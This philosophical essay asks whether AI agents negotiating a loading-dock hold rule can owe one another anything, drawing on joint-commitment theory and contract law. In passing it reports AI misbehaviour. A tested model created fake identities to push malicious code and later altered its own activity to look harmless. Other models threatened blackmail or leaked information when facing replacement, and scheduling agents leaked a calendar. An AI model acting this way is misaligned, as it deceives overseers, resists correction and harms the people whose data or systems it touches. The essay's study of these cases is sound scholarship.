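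The false cancellations suggest a different reply, that an agent's sincerity is often the wrong thing to check. The models refused when told directly to lie, but the deception worked because a dishonest principal gave its agent a false statement as fact and the agent passed it on. Even a perfect judge of the agent's sincerity would have found nothing wrong. Asking for verification of the cancellation was the successful defence. In another test, several students' agents each asked when the professor was free on one day of the week, so that someone could piece together the whole calendar. No single request looked suspicious, and in every run the professor's agent revealed the requested times and named the appointments.

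How much sincerity matters also depends on what an agreement is. Gilbert thinks people can commit themselves jointly even if they are insincere, so an agent that can't tell whether another is sincere could still be party to a joint commitment with it. Bratman requires the parties to have the intentions they seem to have, and to know this about each other, so poor judges of sincerity will find it hard to meet his conditions. Scanlon's principle requires one party to have good reason to think it has assured the other, which is difficult if neither can tell whether the other means what it writes. The booking software at the dock records every hold, so the agents there don't have to rely on each other's word about the past, though they still have to rely on it about the next morning.

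## Whether an artificial agent can be a party

If software can't be party to a commitment, the three dock agents owe each other nothing, even if they interpret the ten-minute limit the same way and trust one another's word. A parking meter can display "Thank you for agreeing to our terms" without having agreed to anything, so an agent needs more than the ability to produce such words. How much more depends on the theory, and there is already some evidence about what current agents can do.

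### What a party may need to be able to do

Bratman's theory requires parties that can form intentions and keep them. Gilbert requires less. A party must have a will that it can express, but it can be committed to a goal it doesn't intend to pursue. Recent models can pursue a goal through many steps. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. But agents don't always keep agreements with others. In Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiments, some agents cancelled a meeting they had booked when one participant objected.

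Gilbert also requires a party to understand that it can't withdraw alone, which the creature Bram didn't understand. Scanlon's principle comes close to requiring this, since someone who has given an assurance stays bound until the other person consents, but Bratman's theory doesn't. The scheduling experiments don't show whether agents understand this, because a professor's agent that left earlier bookings alone may have thought it needed the students' consent, or may just have filled slots in order. A better test would be to offer an agent a more attractive slot after it had agreed to another, and record whether it asks for release, gives notice or just leaves. The agreement would have to be explicit, because even between people, casual joint action may not require permission to leave.

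*Uptake* means recognising that somebody is making a promise or performing a similar speech act. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, treat it as the minimum that the recipient of a promise needs, and all the theories require something like it. The scheduling agents could usually tell a proposal from an acceptance, since they couldn't have booked anything otherwise. They were worse at recognising what ends an arrangement, and often believed false claims that an appointment had been cancelled.

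A party should also be able to answer criticism. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) adopts the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's idea that being committed to something includes being ready to accept criticism for failing at it and to try to do better. Gilbert also requires parties to recognise that a partner is entitled to rebuke them, whereas Bratman requires only that they care whether their plans are consistent.

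Accepting every criticism isn't enough, however. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues challenged the answers of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases. Most of these changes were from wrong to right, but in about 15% of all cases the model went from right to wrong. Those models are now old. Mythos 5 failed in another way when someone challenged it, by altering its earlier activity to look harmless.

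It is less clear whether someone who is owed an action must be able to *make demands*, because an infant can have claims that only other people can press. Gilbert requires parties to have the standing to demand, but Bratman does not. Current agents can write demands, and a few in the scheduling experiments made threats, but the wording of a demand doesn't show whether the agent has the standing to make it.

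Finally, a party may have to be able to refuse. Gilbert requires a party to express readiness to uphold the commitment. If the carrier's agent replies "agreed" to every proposal, its reply is no evidence that it is ready to uphold this one. Models do refuse some things. They refused when Chugh and colleagues told them directly to lie, and in August 2025 Anthropic enabled two of its Claude models to end conversations with persistently abusive users. But an agent at the dock would have to decline a harmless proposal because its principal couldn't keep to it. A closer example is the freight agent that passes a load to an employee when the price leaves its permitted range.

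### Löhr's argument from what criticism does

*Robot rights in joint action* (Löhr, 2022) starts with ordinary cooperation. Arnold and Anita are building a house, and Arnold turns up late without the safety gloves. When Anita criticises him, she implies that he wasn't entitled to do that. When they cook and he praises her for cutting the onions so finely, he implies that she did more than she had to. Such remarks help people work together. By criticising a partner, you tell them what they must do if they want your help in future. Praise encourages them, and an apology signals that you will do better.

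Now suppose that Anita is a *philosophical zombie*, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no conscious experience. Löhr thinks that she could still demand that Arnold be on time. If so, it is hard to see why a robot that behaved in the same way couldn't. His argument has four steps:

1. What words like "entitled" and "owes" do in cooperation largely determines when people use them correctly.
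2. These words do the same job when one of the partners is a robot of the right kind.
3. So people can use them correctly about such a robot.
4. If they do, the robot has the entitlements and duties that the words describe.

Löhr describes a kind of robot, the *cooperob*, that can tell justified criticism from unjustified, state its own conditions for cooperating, and refuse to cooperate if others don't meet them. In one of his examples, a household robot stops making sandwiches for John because he pushes it. It resumes when he apologises, but if he pushes it again, a second apology won't be enough. These abilities don't give the robot the right to vote or any other human right.

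The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Löhr claims only is "not implausible". Words can have their intended effect without being true, as when scolding a dog keeps it away from the dinner table. According to research that Fleig-Goldstein cites, dogs look guilty when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong, so an owner may mistake the look for a sign that the dog knows it misbehaved. The problem is worse between software agents, because an error code can do much of what criticism does. If the booking software returns "hold refused: last hold expired", the carrier's agent learns the conditions for further cooperation, but nobody would conclude that it owes the software anything.

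Löhr can answer that a dog can't dispute a criticism and booking software can't weigh reasons for refusing. This seems right, but then the conclusion rests on the robot's abilities, and the usefulness of the words adds little support.

Another objection is that a being without experiences can't owe or be owed anything. Anyone who believes this will deny that zombie Anita has claims on Arnold, and the example gives them no reason to reconsider. Still, it isn't obvious why consciousness should matter to an obligation about loading slots. Green and Michel point out that someone can plan to learn Japanese before turning fifty without the plan feeling like anything. If Gilbert is right that joint commitments create obligations that aren't moral, a party may not need to be able to suffer or feel guilty either. The objection is stronger if, as Scanlon thinks, the obligation is moral.

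Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, doubts that robots act jointly. On his theory, people act jointly when each does a part to bring about the same end, and each has that end only if the others do. Two robots could lift a piano onto a truck, adjusting to each other with neither in charge. But Miller thinks they would have no beliefs or intentions and would be serving a function that somebody else had programmed into them, so he calls the lift a "joint doing" rather than a joint action. Löhr anticipates this objection and replies that a kind of proto-cooperation is enough for his argument. But he then can't take obligations from Gilbert's account without further argument, because she derives them from genuine joint commitment.

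The remark about programmed functions may not be enough to support Miller's conclusion. A human dispatcher doesn't choose the carrier's goals, but she can still make agreements at the dock. Miller could reply that the dispatcher chose her job and can leave it, which again makes the ability to refuse important.

Löhr also argues that the duties belong to the robot, not to the company that owns it. If Arnold asks the robot why the soup is too salty, it can offer an excuse or an apology, while the company could only send him to an engineer who would explain the algorithm. The argument is less convincing at the dock, where the carrier's dispatcher could explain the long hold as well as the agent.

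### The parallel with companies

A company has no brain and no feelings of its own, yet people say that it owes them money or an apology. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that software could be responsible for its actions in the same way. For him, an *intentional agent* has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Companies and some AI systems already qualify. To be responsible, an agent must meet three further conditions:

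- **Moral agency:** it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to make them.
- **Control:** it has the control required to choose between its options.

Well-organised companies meet these conditions through procedures such as ethics committees. Philip Pettit, who has worked with List on group agency, calls such companies *conversable*, because outsiders can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back. List sees no barrier in principle to conversable software, though he doesn't claim that any exists yet.

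Part of the appeal of treating a company as responsible is practical. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Holding the company itself responsible might have filled that gap. List does not rest his case on this, because wanting to blame a hurricane for its damage doesn't make it responsible.

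One objection to List's comparison of software with companies is that companies may be conversable only because they employ people who are. List replies that conversability, like agency, can come about in different ways, and that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons. This answers the charge that conversable software is impossible, but gives no reason to expect it. List also supports a controversial claim about software with a claim about companies that is itself contested. Fourie, who sorts kinds of agency by how widely people accept them, classes companies as conventional *legal* agents but contested *moral* ones, and thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the conditions for moral agency.

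Miller denies that robots can meet the first condition. He argues that they don't care about anything, so they may comply with a moral rule, but its being moral can't be their reason. A designer can only replace the rule with something measurable, such as a rule about weapons and uniforms in place of "don't kill innocent people". Such substitutes fail when a spy dresses as a civilian, or when principles conflict and require judgement. Miller concludes that robots can't properly occupy institutional roles whose duties are partly moral, such as that of a police officer.

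Some of this looks dated when applied to language models, which work directly with words such as "innocent" and "fair". The judge models in earlier experiments applied rules as vague as "be warm", though not consistently. But more accurate verdicts wouldn't satisfy Miller, who suspects that a being without moral emotions can't make genuine moral judgements. List's conditions require only making the judgement and responding to it. Whether they leave something out is an old dispute about morality that experiments on models are unlikely to settle.

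The ten-minute limit may not require so much. An agent can time ten minutes without moral insight, and on Gilbert's account an overrun is a breach even when nobody has done anything immoral. Moral judgement matters when there are reasons to break the rule. If a truck of medicine is waiting, somebody has to decide whether to keep the slot for it. An agent that couldn't make such decisions might still be a party to the agreement, though a poor one.

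### Committing and only seeming to

Models learn from text in which people make commitments, and developers then reward the models for cooperative replies. A model will therefore probably write "I commit" whether or not it is committed. Raphaël Millière argues that safety training similarly produces only "shallow alignment", in which models learn to refuse certain prompts and repeat safety phrases, but not to resolve conflicts between norms in new cases.

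Fleig-Goldstein agrees that a disposition to behave in a certain way isn't yet a commitment. He doubts that looking inside a model will help, since attempts to read a model's beliefs from its internal states have failed on changes as simple as negating a sentence. He proposes to test behaviour instead. Let $g$ be a goal, $e$ a setting and $c$ a system's constraints, such as limited memory or misleading information. Let $S_c$ be the strategies available under those constraints, and let $P(s,g,e)$ be how well strategy $s$ achieves the goal. The system is *resource-rational* if its actual strategy $s_c$ does at least as well as any other:

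$$s_c \in \arg\max_{s \in S_c} P(s,g,e).$$

A system has a *meta-reflective capacity* toward $g$ if this remains true when someone changes $c$, usually because it notices that its old strategy no longer works and switches to another. The capacity is unbounded if this remains true under every change. Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has such a capacity. One commitment is stronger than another if the constraints that defeat it are only some of those that defeat the other.

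Suppose the carrier's agent has always released its holds by pressing the same button after ten minutes. A tester removes the button, shortens the agent's memory and sends it a message claiming the limit is now thirty minutes. An agent acting only from habit would start holding slots past the ten minutes. An agent committed in this sense would look for another way to release the slot, set a reminder and check the message against the original agreement.

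The test can also distinguish weakness from a different understanding of the rule. Fleig-Goldstein imagines two vegans who would both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island. The first thinks this would be wrong, while the second thinks survival is an exception. More willpower would change only the first vegan's behaviour. Similarly, the carrier's agent might overrun because it loses track of time while waiting for a driver, or because it thinks the rule has an exception for drivers' hours. A reminder would help only in the first case.

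The evidence so far is modest. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, but GPT-4 would not. Fleig-Goldstein counts GPT-4's refusal to agree as a genuine but limited commitment to rational norms. But when asked for a room with no elephant, many image generators drew one, apologised and then drew another. An agent that apologised for every overrun and then overran again would fail in the same way. Fleig-Goldstein thinks a system that cannot correct such errors is too incompetent to hold responsible.

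The test is good at exposing empty statements of commitment, but an agent may pass it without being committed to the other parties. A chess program that kept finding ways to win as its resources changed would count as committed to winning, although it owes the win to nobody. Likewise, an agent might keep to the ten-minute limit under every change because its own principal prefers short holds. To find a commitment to the other parties, a tester would also have to vary who excuses the agent. If the agent kept to the limit when an outside carrier's agent said it could ignore it, but stopped when all the parties agreed to suspend the rule, its behaviour would depend on the consent of those entitled to give it. That is much closer to what Gilbert describes.

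*(How) Can robots make commitments?* (Michael and Salice, 2014) treats the problem as one of design and discusses robots that enter into commitments, are motivated to honour them, and expect others to be motivated too. A developer could build in some of these features without the rest. An agent that only imitated commitment would use the right words without being motivated to act on them. Another agent might keep every agreement but expect nothing from its partners, so it would never notice that it had grounds for complaint.

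### Can a machine promise?

On Reinach's view, an agent can be a party if it can make a promise. Promising, like asserting and warning, is a *speech act*, an act one can perform by saying that one is performing it, and meaning it. On Paul Grice's influential account, to mean something is to intend to affect an audience, partly by having the audience recognize that intention. Many people hesitate to attribute such intentions to a machine.

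Green and Michel argue that speech acts don't always need elaborate intentions about the audience. When a tax official writes that someone owes the State of Missouri $198 and will owe more after June, the letter contains an assertion and a warning. The official doesn't need such intentions because she has the state's authority and keeps to what the state has already committed itself to. She is the state's *proxy*. A machine could be a proxy too, if it had objectives in a fairly undemanding sense that doesn't require consciousness. They think an imagined robot police officer would qualify if it could question drivers and choose between a warning and a fine, but a simple system for posting speeding fines would not.

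Their argument covers assertions, directives and warnings, but they doubt that it extends to all speech acts, since a sincere apology, for example, requires regret. If the argument did extend to promises, the carrier's agent could promise, as the carrier's proxy, to keep to the ten-minute limit. The carrier would then owe this to the retailer, but the agents would still owe each other nothing.

The outcome is less clear when no principal authorised the promise. Suppose the carrier has authorised its agent to accept limits of ten minutes or more, but the agent accepts five. The retailer plans its trucks around five-minute holds. The carrier denies that it agreed to this, and if software cannot have obligations, the agent owes the retailer nothing either.

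On Hohfeld's analysis, every claim has a matching duty, so the retailer has a claim only if somebody owes performance. If nobody does, the promise failed and the retailer has only a disappointed expectation.

This fits a definition of a *responsibility gap* that List takes from Johannes Himmelreich. Such a gap exists when an entity that is only minimally an agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a person who did the same would be responsible. A human agent could be responsible here, since in English law someone who claims authority he lacks can be liable to those who rely on the claim.

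List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility themselves or their legal representatives take it on. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they weren't at fault. This might compensate the retailer for its late trucks, but it wouldn't create a duty to release the slot after five minutes, which is what the retailer thought it had been promised.

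### Dispositions that a developer installed

Gilbert explains obligation by joint authorship, so it matters whose will the agent expresses when it says "agreed". If a developer trained the agent to accept reasonable proposals and stick to them, the developer might seem to be the real author. Miller's remark that robots can choose only the means to goals people have given them suggests the same.

This objection seems to prove too much, since it would also apply to human upbringing. Parents teach children to keep promises long before the children can judge the lesson, and nobody thinks that the promises those children later make are really their parents' promises. List draws a similar comparison: parents do much to make a person who she is, but as an adult she is a separate agent, and they aren't normally responsible for what she does.

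Derk Pereboom, in *Living without Free Will* (2001), uses the comparison in the opposite direction. He starts with a man whose thoughts neuroscientists control, moves to a man shaped by a strict upbringing, and ends with an ordinary person in a world where every event has prior causes. Pereboom finds no point in the series at which responsibility could begin, so he concludes that nobody deserves blame in the most basic sense. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain how manipulation differs from upbringing, and can then ask whether an AI's training is more like manipulation or upbringing.

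Training a model differs from raising a child. A grown child can question what she learned and may give it up, and her parents can't change her overnight. A model can question an instruction during a conversation, but it usually has no say in its training, and its developer can replace it with a version that has different tendencies. Parents also don't usually raise a child to represent one side in a negotiation.

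It also matters which dispositions the developer gave the agent. A general tendency to keep agreements doesn't settle which agreements the agent will make. Suppose the carrier's agent compared the ten-minute limit with the time its drivers usually need, and could have declined. Its acceptance then depended on its own reasoning, much as a well-brought-up person's would. If its instructions were to accept any limit of ten minutes or more, the principal had already decided and the agent only passed on the answer, like the tax official. Gilbert's story about manufactured creatures assumes that they can make joint commitments, and an agent's origin does seem a weak reason to exclude it, but the developer's continuing control over the agent is a better one.

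### Joint action with less on one side

Strasser (2024) argues in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* that people and AI systems can take part in *asymmetric* joint actions, in which the partners have different abilities. Strasser therefore rejects the choice between treating AI systems as mere tools and as full partners. Adults and small children also do things together, although the children lack much of what theories like Bratman's require. Asymmetric joint actions require a minimal kind of agency, an exchange of social information, some ability to anticipate what the other will do, and a *minimal sense of commitment*. This sense of commitment can be just an expectation about one's partner or a motivation to do one's own part, and in the most minimal case only the human has it.

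A sense of commitment isn't an obligation, and most of the obligations Gilbert describes wouldn't hold if the machine had no expectations and couldn't recognise a demand as something to answer. Such a machine couldn't hold its partner to anything or release them, and its partner couldn't meaningfully call it to order.

Some obligations might still hold in one direction only. An adult who tells a child that they will finish a puzzle together owes the child something, even if the child owes nothing in return. But this is plausible partly because the child can be disappointed, and it is doubtful whether anything matters to current AI systems in that way. Other obligations would be to the people responsible for the machine. Löhr accepts that a hiker who abandons a simple robot in the mountains owes an explanation at most to the company that rented it to him.

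Strasser's most minimal case needs a human partner, so it doesn't apply to the dock, where software sent all three messages. There, at least one of the agents would itself need to have the expectation or the motivation. If the retailer's agent expects the slot after ten minutes and the carrier's agent is motivated to release it, they might be acting together in Strasser's sense, and the dock could run smoothly.

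If the judgements that Gomez-Lavin and Rachar collected about casual joint action are a guide, this might create a duty to give notice before leaving, though not a duty to ask permission. Even a duty to give notice requires someone who can owe it. The carrier, the warehouse and the retailer can owe each other fair warning whether or not their agents can owe anything.

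## Who is bound: the model, the running copy or the principal

If somebody owes the retailer a free slot because the carrier's agent agreed to the ten-minute limit, it isn't obvious who. A person who makes a promise has one body and one memory, so nobody has to ask which part of her made it. But a software agent's operators can copy, delete and replace its parts separately, and the staff of the firm it acts for may never have seen the message.

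### Five candidates

The debtor could be any of these:

- **The trained model**, the file of numbers that training produced. Thousands of unrelated customers may use the same one.
- **A running copy**, the model at work on one conversation.
- **The deployed agent**, which includes a model but also an account at the dock, instructions, tools and stored memory.
- **The deploying firm**, which operates the agent. This could be a software company that rents the agent to the carrier.
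- **The principal**, which is the carrier.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the model from the program around it, which Burgess calls the AI agent. The model handles each request as a separate transaction and keeps no memory of earlier ones. The agent collects information about the situation, sends it to the model and decides whether to act on the reply. If the model recommends holding a slot for an hour, the agent places the hold. Burgess makes each part responsible for its own choices and gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility.

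The party bound by an obligation has to exist when the obligation falls due, and the other party has to be able to find it. The bound party should also be able to fulfil the obligation, or at least get someone else to. Three mishaps at the dock show how well the model, the running copy and the principal meet these requirements.

### Lost memories, new models and second copies

In the first mishap, the carrier's agent accepts the limit on Monday, and that night a fault deletes its conversation history. On Tuesday the agent holds a slot for twenty-five minutes. When the retailer's agent complains, the carrier's agent answers that it has no record of a limit.

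Forgetting a debt doesn't usually cancel it. Someone who forgets that she borrowed twenty euros still owes them, and should pay once she sees the evidence. The same would be true of the deployed agent, which still has its account and instructions and can read Monday's messages if the retailer's agent posts them again. But if only the running copy was bound, it disappeared when the conversation ended, and most agreements between agents would expire within hours even though neither side had released the other.

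The deployed agent is a weaker candidate if the fault also wipes its instructions, leaving only an account name. A person with total amnesia is still the same living body, but the carrier could connect different software to the old account. The carrier is the same firm on Tuesday in either case. It would also be the one to blame if it deleted the history every night to avoid its agreements.

In the second mishap, the memory survives, but the carrier's supplier replaces the model at midnight. The new model finds a note in the agent's memory: "We agreed not to hold unconfirmed slots for more than ten minutes."

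If the old model were the debtor, the debt would no longer bind anyone at the dock once the model was replaced. The old model may still be in use elsewhere, but it can't release a loading slot. Whether the deployed agent is still the same party is harder to say. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of how people can govern AI agents, points out that an agent can change after a task is delegated to it. A company also keeps its debts when its staff change, but it has procedures that make new staff answer for old commitments. If the updated agent treats Monday's agreement as its own and accepts criticism for Monday's overruns, there is some reason to call it the same party. If it treats the note as information about a predecessor, it is more like a new dispatcher who finds the previous one's promises in a drawer and ought to honour them only because her employer is bound by them.

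For the third mishap, suppose the carrier runs two copies of its agent. At nine, one agrees with the retailer's agent to give up the two o'clock slot. A minute later, the other agrees with the warehouse's agent to keep that slot and collect a transfer load. Neither copy can see the other's conversation.

We could treat the copies as separate debtors, as suggested by Burgess's remark that a cloned human being would be an autonomous agent and not the responsibility of the original. Each copy would then have made one sensible promise. But both promises concern a single slot in the carrier's account, so at least one copy will break its promise, perhaps through no fault of its own. The disappointed party would have a complaint against a process that may soon shut down.

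Treating the trained model as the debtor is stranger, because the model would owe whatever any of its copies had promised to anyone. If a second carrier at the dock rented the same model and the two carriers' agents made an agreement, the model would be both debtor and creditor, and could release itself from the obligation at any time.

Treating the deployed agent as the one bound works better here. If the two copies share an account and instructions, we can describe them as one agent that has double-booked itself, as people do. Treating the carrier as bound is clearer still. When two salespeople in the same showroom sell the same car, the dealer owes it to both buyers and has to compensate one of them, regardless of how the salespeople are related.

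The principal is therefore the most stable debtor in all three cases. If any of the software owes something as well, the deployed agent is the best candidate. A software company that rents the agent out would also still exist after each mishap, but it has no trucks and may serve several rival carriers at the same dock. It owes the carrier a working service, but it would take a further reason to show that it owes slots to the retailer.

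### When an agent's word binds its principal

The carrier is bound by what its agent accepted only if the agent had the authority to accept it. American law has three main ways to establish that authority. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law-firm article, predicts that courts will apply them to AI agents, but the question is unsettled.

An agent has *actual authority* if its principal has given it permission, through explicit instructions and settings or by repeatedly letting it do the same kind of task. It has *apparent authority* if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe it is authorised. A principal that knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act *ratifies* it and is then bound by it.

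The agent that accepted a five-minute limit lacked actual authority, because it had permission to accept only limits of ten minutes or more. But if the carrier had told everyone at the dock that its agent "handles all our bookings", the retailer could argue that the agent had apparent authority. If the carrier's managers then learned of the limit and spent a month using slots that others had released early because of it, the retailer could also argue that the carrier had ratified the agreement. If either argument succeeded, the carrier would owe performance, even though it never wanted this limit.

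The limits of an agent's implied permission are hard to determine. In an example from PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*, someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but not necessarily a nonrefundable fare or travel insurance. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms a merchant offers and those the agent accepts, and pauses expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

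Another solution is to state the authority in a form that other agents can check. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates *ownership*, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from *delegation*, which gives the agent temporary permission to act. In its example, a user signs a digital credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two stated times. She can withdraw the permission early if the agent misbehaves. The carrier could issue a similar credential for limits of ten minutes or more, valid until Friday. A retailer's agent that could easily have checked this credential would have a weak case for relying on a five-minute limit.

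The carrier's agent might pass the negotiation to a second agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes that authority can shrink but not grow when it is passed on this way. The carrier's agent could permit the second agent to accept only limits of fifteen minutes or more, but it couldn't let the second agent accept a five-minute limit unless it had that permission itself.

### Why one agent can't promise another's conduct

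Burgess's argument comes from Promise Theory, which studies how independent agents cooperate by announcing what they intend to do. Its basic axiom is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." Burgess means this as a fact about control, not a ban. The carrier's agent can announce that the retailer's truck will leave the dock by two, but it doesn't control the truck, so the announcement is at most a prediction. It can instead make a conditional promise, such as to finish unloading by three if the retailer's truck has left by two.

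Taken literally, the axiom also prevents the agent from promising anything for the carrier. It is still compatible with the law on authority if the carrier makes the promise itself. By authorising the agent, the carrier undertakes to stand by whatever the agent accepts within certain limits, and the agent's message only fills in the details. Gilbert's example, in which Jane tells Tom to decide where the two of them go, works the same way. Joint commitment also fits the axiom, because each party expresses only its own readiness.

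But in this theory, an agent doesn't necessarily owe it to another agent to keep a promise. Burgess counts any signal of what something will do as a promise, so a door handle promises to open a door by its shape and position. He also holds that responsibility lies downstream, with whoever accepts an offer, because the recipient can always arrange a second one in case the first fails. By this reasoning, the retailer should have booked a spare slot. The retailer still has a complaint against the carrier, even if booking a spare may be prudent. Spare bookings would also defeat the purpose of the rule, because the dock would have more idle holds than before if everyone made them.

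### Passing on an obligation

The carrier's agent may be able to hand over an obligation of its own even if it can't promise what another agent will do. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026) argue in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* that agents can delegate obligations to one another but not intentions.

One framework builds on an international standard for describing the computer systems of large organisations. It represents each obligation by a *burden token*, held by whoever has to meet the obligation. An agent can pass the token to another by a speech act, such as assigning a task, and the system records each transfer. An intention, by contrast, combines a goal, a plan and a readiness to commit to the plan. No other agent can inherit it, because it is a state of one agent.

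Milosevic and Rabhi illustrate this with software that recommends clinical trials for patients. A physician has to decide whether to enrol each patient. When the staff changes, the hospital can transfer this duty to another physician, but she has to form her own intention to keep the patient safe.

The distinction helps with the case in which the carrier's supplier replaced its model overnight. In this framework the duty to release slots can belong to a role, "the carrier's booking agent", which different agents can fill at different times and several can fill at once. The new model takes over the duty but may not form the intention to fulfil it. If it doesn't, the shared intention behind the rule could end, on Bratman's theory. On Gilbert's, the joint commitment could continue if the party to it was something that lasted through the update, such as the carrier.

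The claim about obligations is too broad. Milosevic and Rabhi's formula lets any agent delegate any obligation to any other, and doesn't mention the creditor's consent. In contract law, someone who delegates work usually remains liable for it unless the creditor accepts the substitute. Without a condition like this, the carrier's agent could hand its duty to a program that has no access to the booking software, and the only program that owed the retailer anything would be unable to perform the duty.

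*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to the legal rule, because it requires an agent that delegates a task to monitor it and intervene if a failure threatens the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) instead defines delegation to include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. That may suit a firm that organises its own agents, but a creditor in another firm needs to know who now owes performance and to have some say in the transfer.

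It is also unclear whether an agent that holds a burden token owes anything. The token records what a system requires the agent to do, and Milosevic and Rabhi leave legal responsibility with the people or organisations the agent acts for.

### What contract law settles

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. The text, published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), starts from the principle that a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed what a system did to form it.

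Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, they use it. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who used the system to take it, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. According to the guide, relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. At the dock these would usually point to the carrier, even if it rents its agent from a software company. Article 10 adds that, unless other law provides otherwise, nobody escapes the consequences of breaking a legal rule just by using an automated system.

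An optional article covers surprising agreements. Suppose the carrier's agent accepts a limit of thirty seconds, which no carrier could keep. The retailer can't rely on the acceptance if the carrier could not reasonably have expected it and the retailer knew, or should have known, that the carrier didn't expect it. A thirty-second limit probably meets both conditions, but a five-minute limit is less likely to, because some carriers may work that fast.

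American law has had a similar rule for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under section 14 (for one state's version, see the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*), the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or what terms resulted. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

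*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of more detailed standard terms that businesses could include in their contracts. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft.

Courts have been reluctant to treat the software as the responsible party. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts how Air Canada's chatbot gave a traveller wrong information about claiming a bereavement discount. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it wrote. The tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay.

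So if the ten-minute rule is a contract, the carrier is a party to it and the carrier's agent isn't. Whether it is a contract depends on ordinary national law, and a court might decide that the firms never meant a working rule in a chat channel to be enforceable. But the agent could still owe something in another sense. Some of the reasons for excluding software concern remedies, since an agent can't pay damages or appear in court. Those are good reasons for a court not to treat the agent as a party, but obligations can exist where courts won't enforce them. A fifteen-year-old may be able to back out of many contracts and still owe it to a friend to keep a promise.

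UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will. If that is true, an agent can't express readiness in Gilbert's sense. But the guide assumes this as a starting point for writing commercial law and doesn't defend it against philosophers who disagree.

### Binding agents through their principals

Since only the principals can make enforceable agreements, they could make the agreement themselves and build agents that refuse to break it. This is the idea behind *law-following AI*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for agents that are loyal to their principals but won't violate applicable law. *Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to agreements between states. A treaty-following agent carries out its state's instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty.

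The article's case for such agents is about trust between states. A state may intend to keep a treaty and still have trouble convincing others that its AI agents will. A "loyal-but-lawless" agent, as the article calls it, might violate the treaty whenever this seemed to benefit the state, even without an order, and other states couldn't tell whether the state had ordered the violation. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders or leak them to the press. The article cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. If states could show that their agents would refuse, less intrusive inspections might be enough for them to trust each other.

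The article does not cover private agents, but the firms at the dock could try something similar. They could sign a one-page agreement containing the ten-minute limit, configure their agents to refuse any order that would break it, and let an outside tester examine all three agents in confidence. The carrier's night manager could then no longer get the carrier's agent to hold a slot for half an hour.

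The manager could still hold the slot by hand, or with another agent that the agreement doesn't cover, so the firms would have to cover everything that can make a booking. *Treaty-Following AI* raises the same problem about which of a state's agents a treaty should constrain. The article also acknowledges that it is difficult to design AI systems that reliably obey any set of constraints. It cites tests in which leading models threatened blackmail or leaked information when they faced replacement, often despite direct orders not to. The tester would also have to repeat the tests after every update.

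An agent that refuses orders also has to interpret the agreement, and models from different developers often interpret the same rule differently. If the carrier's agent reads "confirm" more strictly than the others do, the carrier will lose slots it was entitled to keep. The firms could name a person to settle such questions, much as the article considers special tribunals for treaties, but a ruling that takes a week won't help much when a truck is already waiting.

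Even if all of this worked, the agents wouldn't owe each other anything. *Treaty-Following AI* explicitly doesn't treat them as having legal duties. The carrier owes the retailer compliance, and its agent's refusal to break the agreement is a commitment device that makes a breach harder, just as a speed limiter helps a haulage firm keep a promise to drive slowly. For many purposes the firms may not need anything more.

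### When the principal gives the opposite order

Suppose the firms have made no such arrangement, and on a busy Friday the retailer's manager orders its agent to hold three slots all afternoon without confirming them. If the agent had authority to accept the limit, the retailer is still bound by it, because a party can't release itself from an obligation it owes to others. There are at least three views about what the agent itself owes to the carrier and the warehouse.

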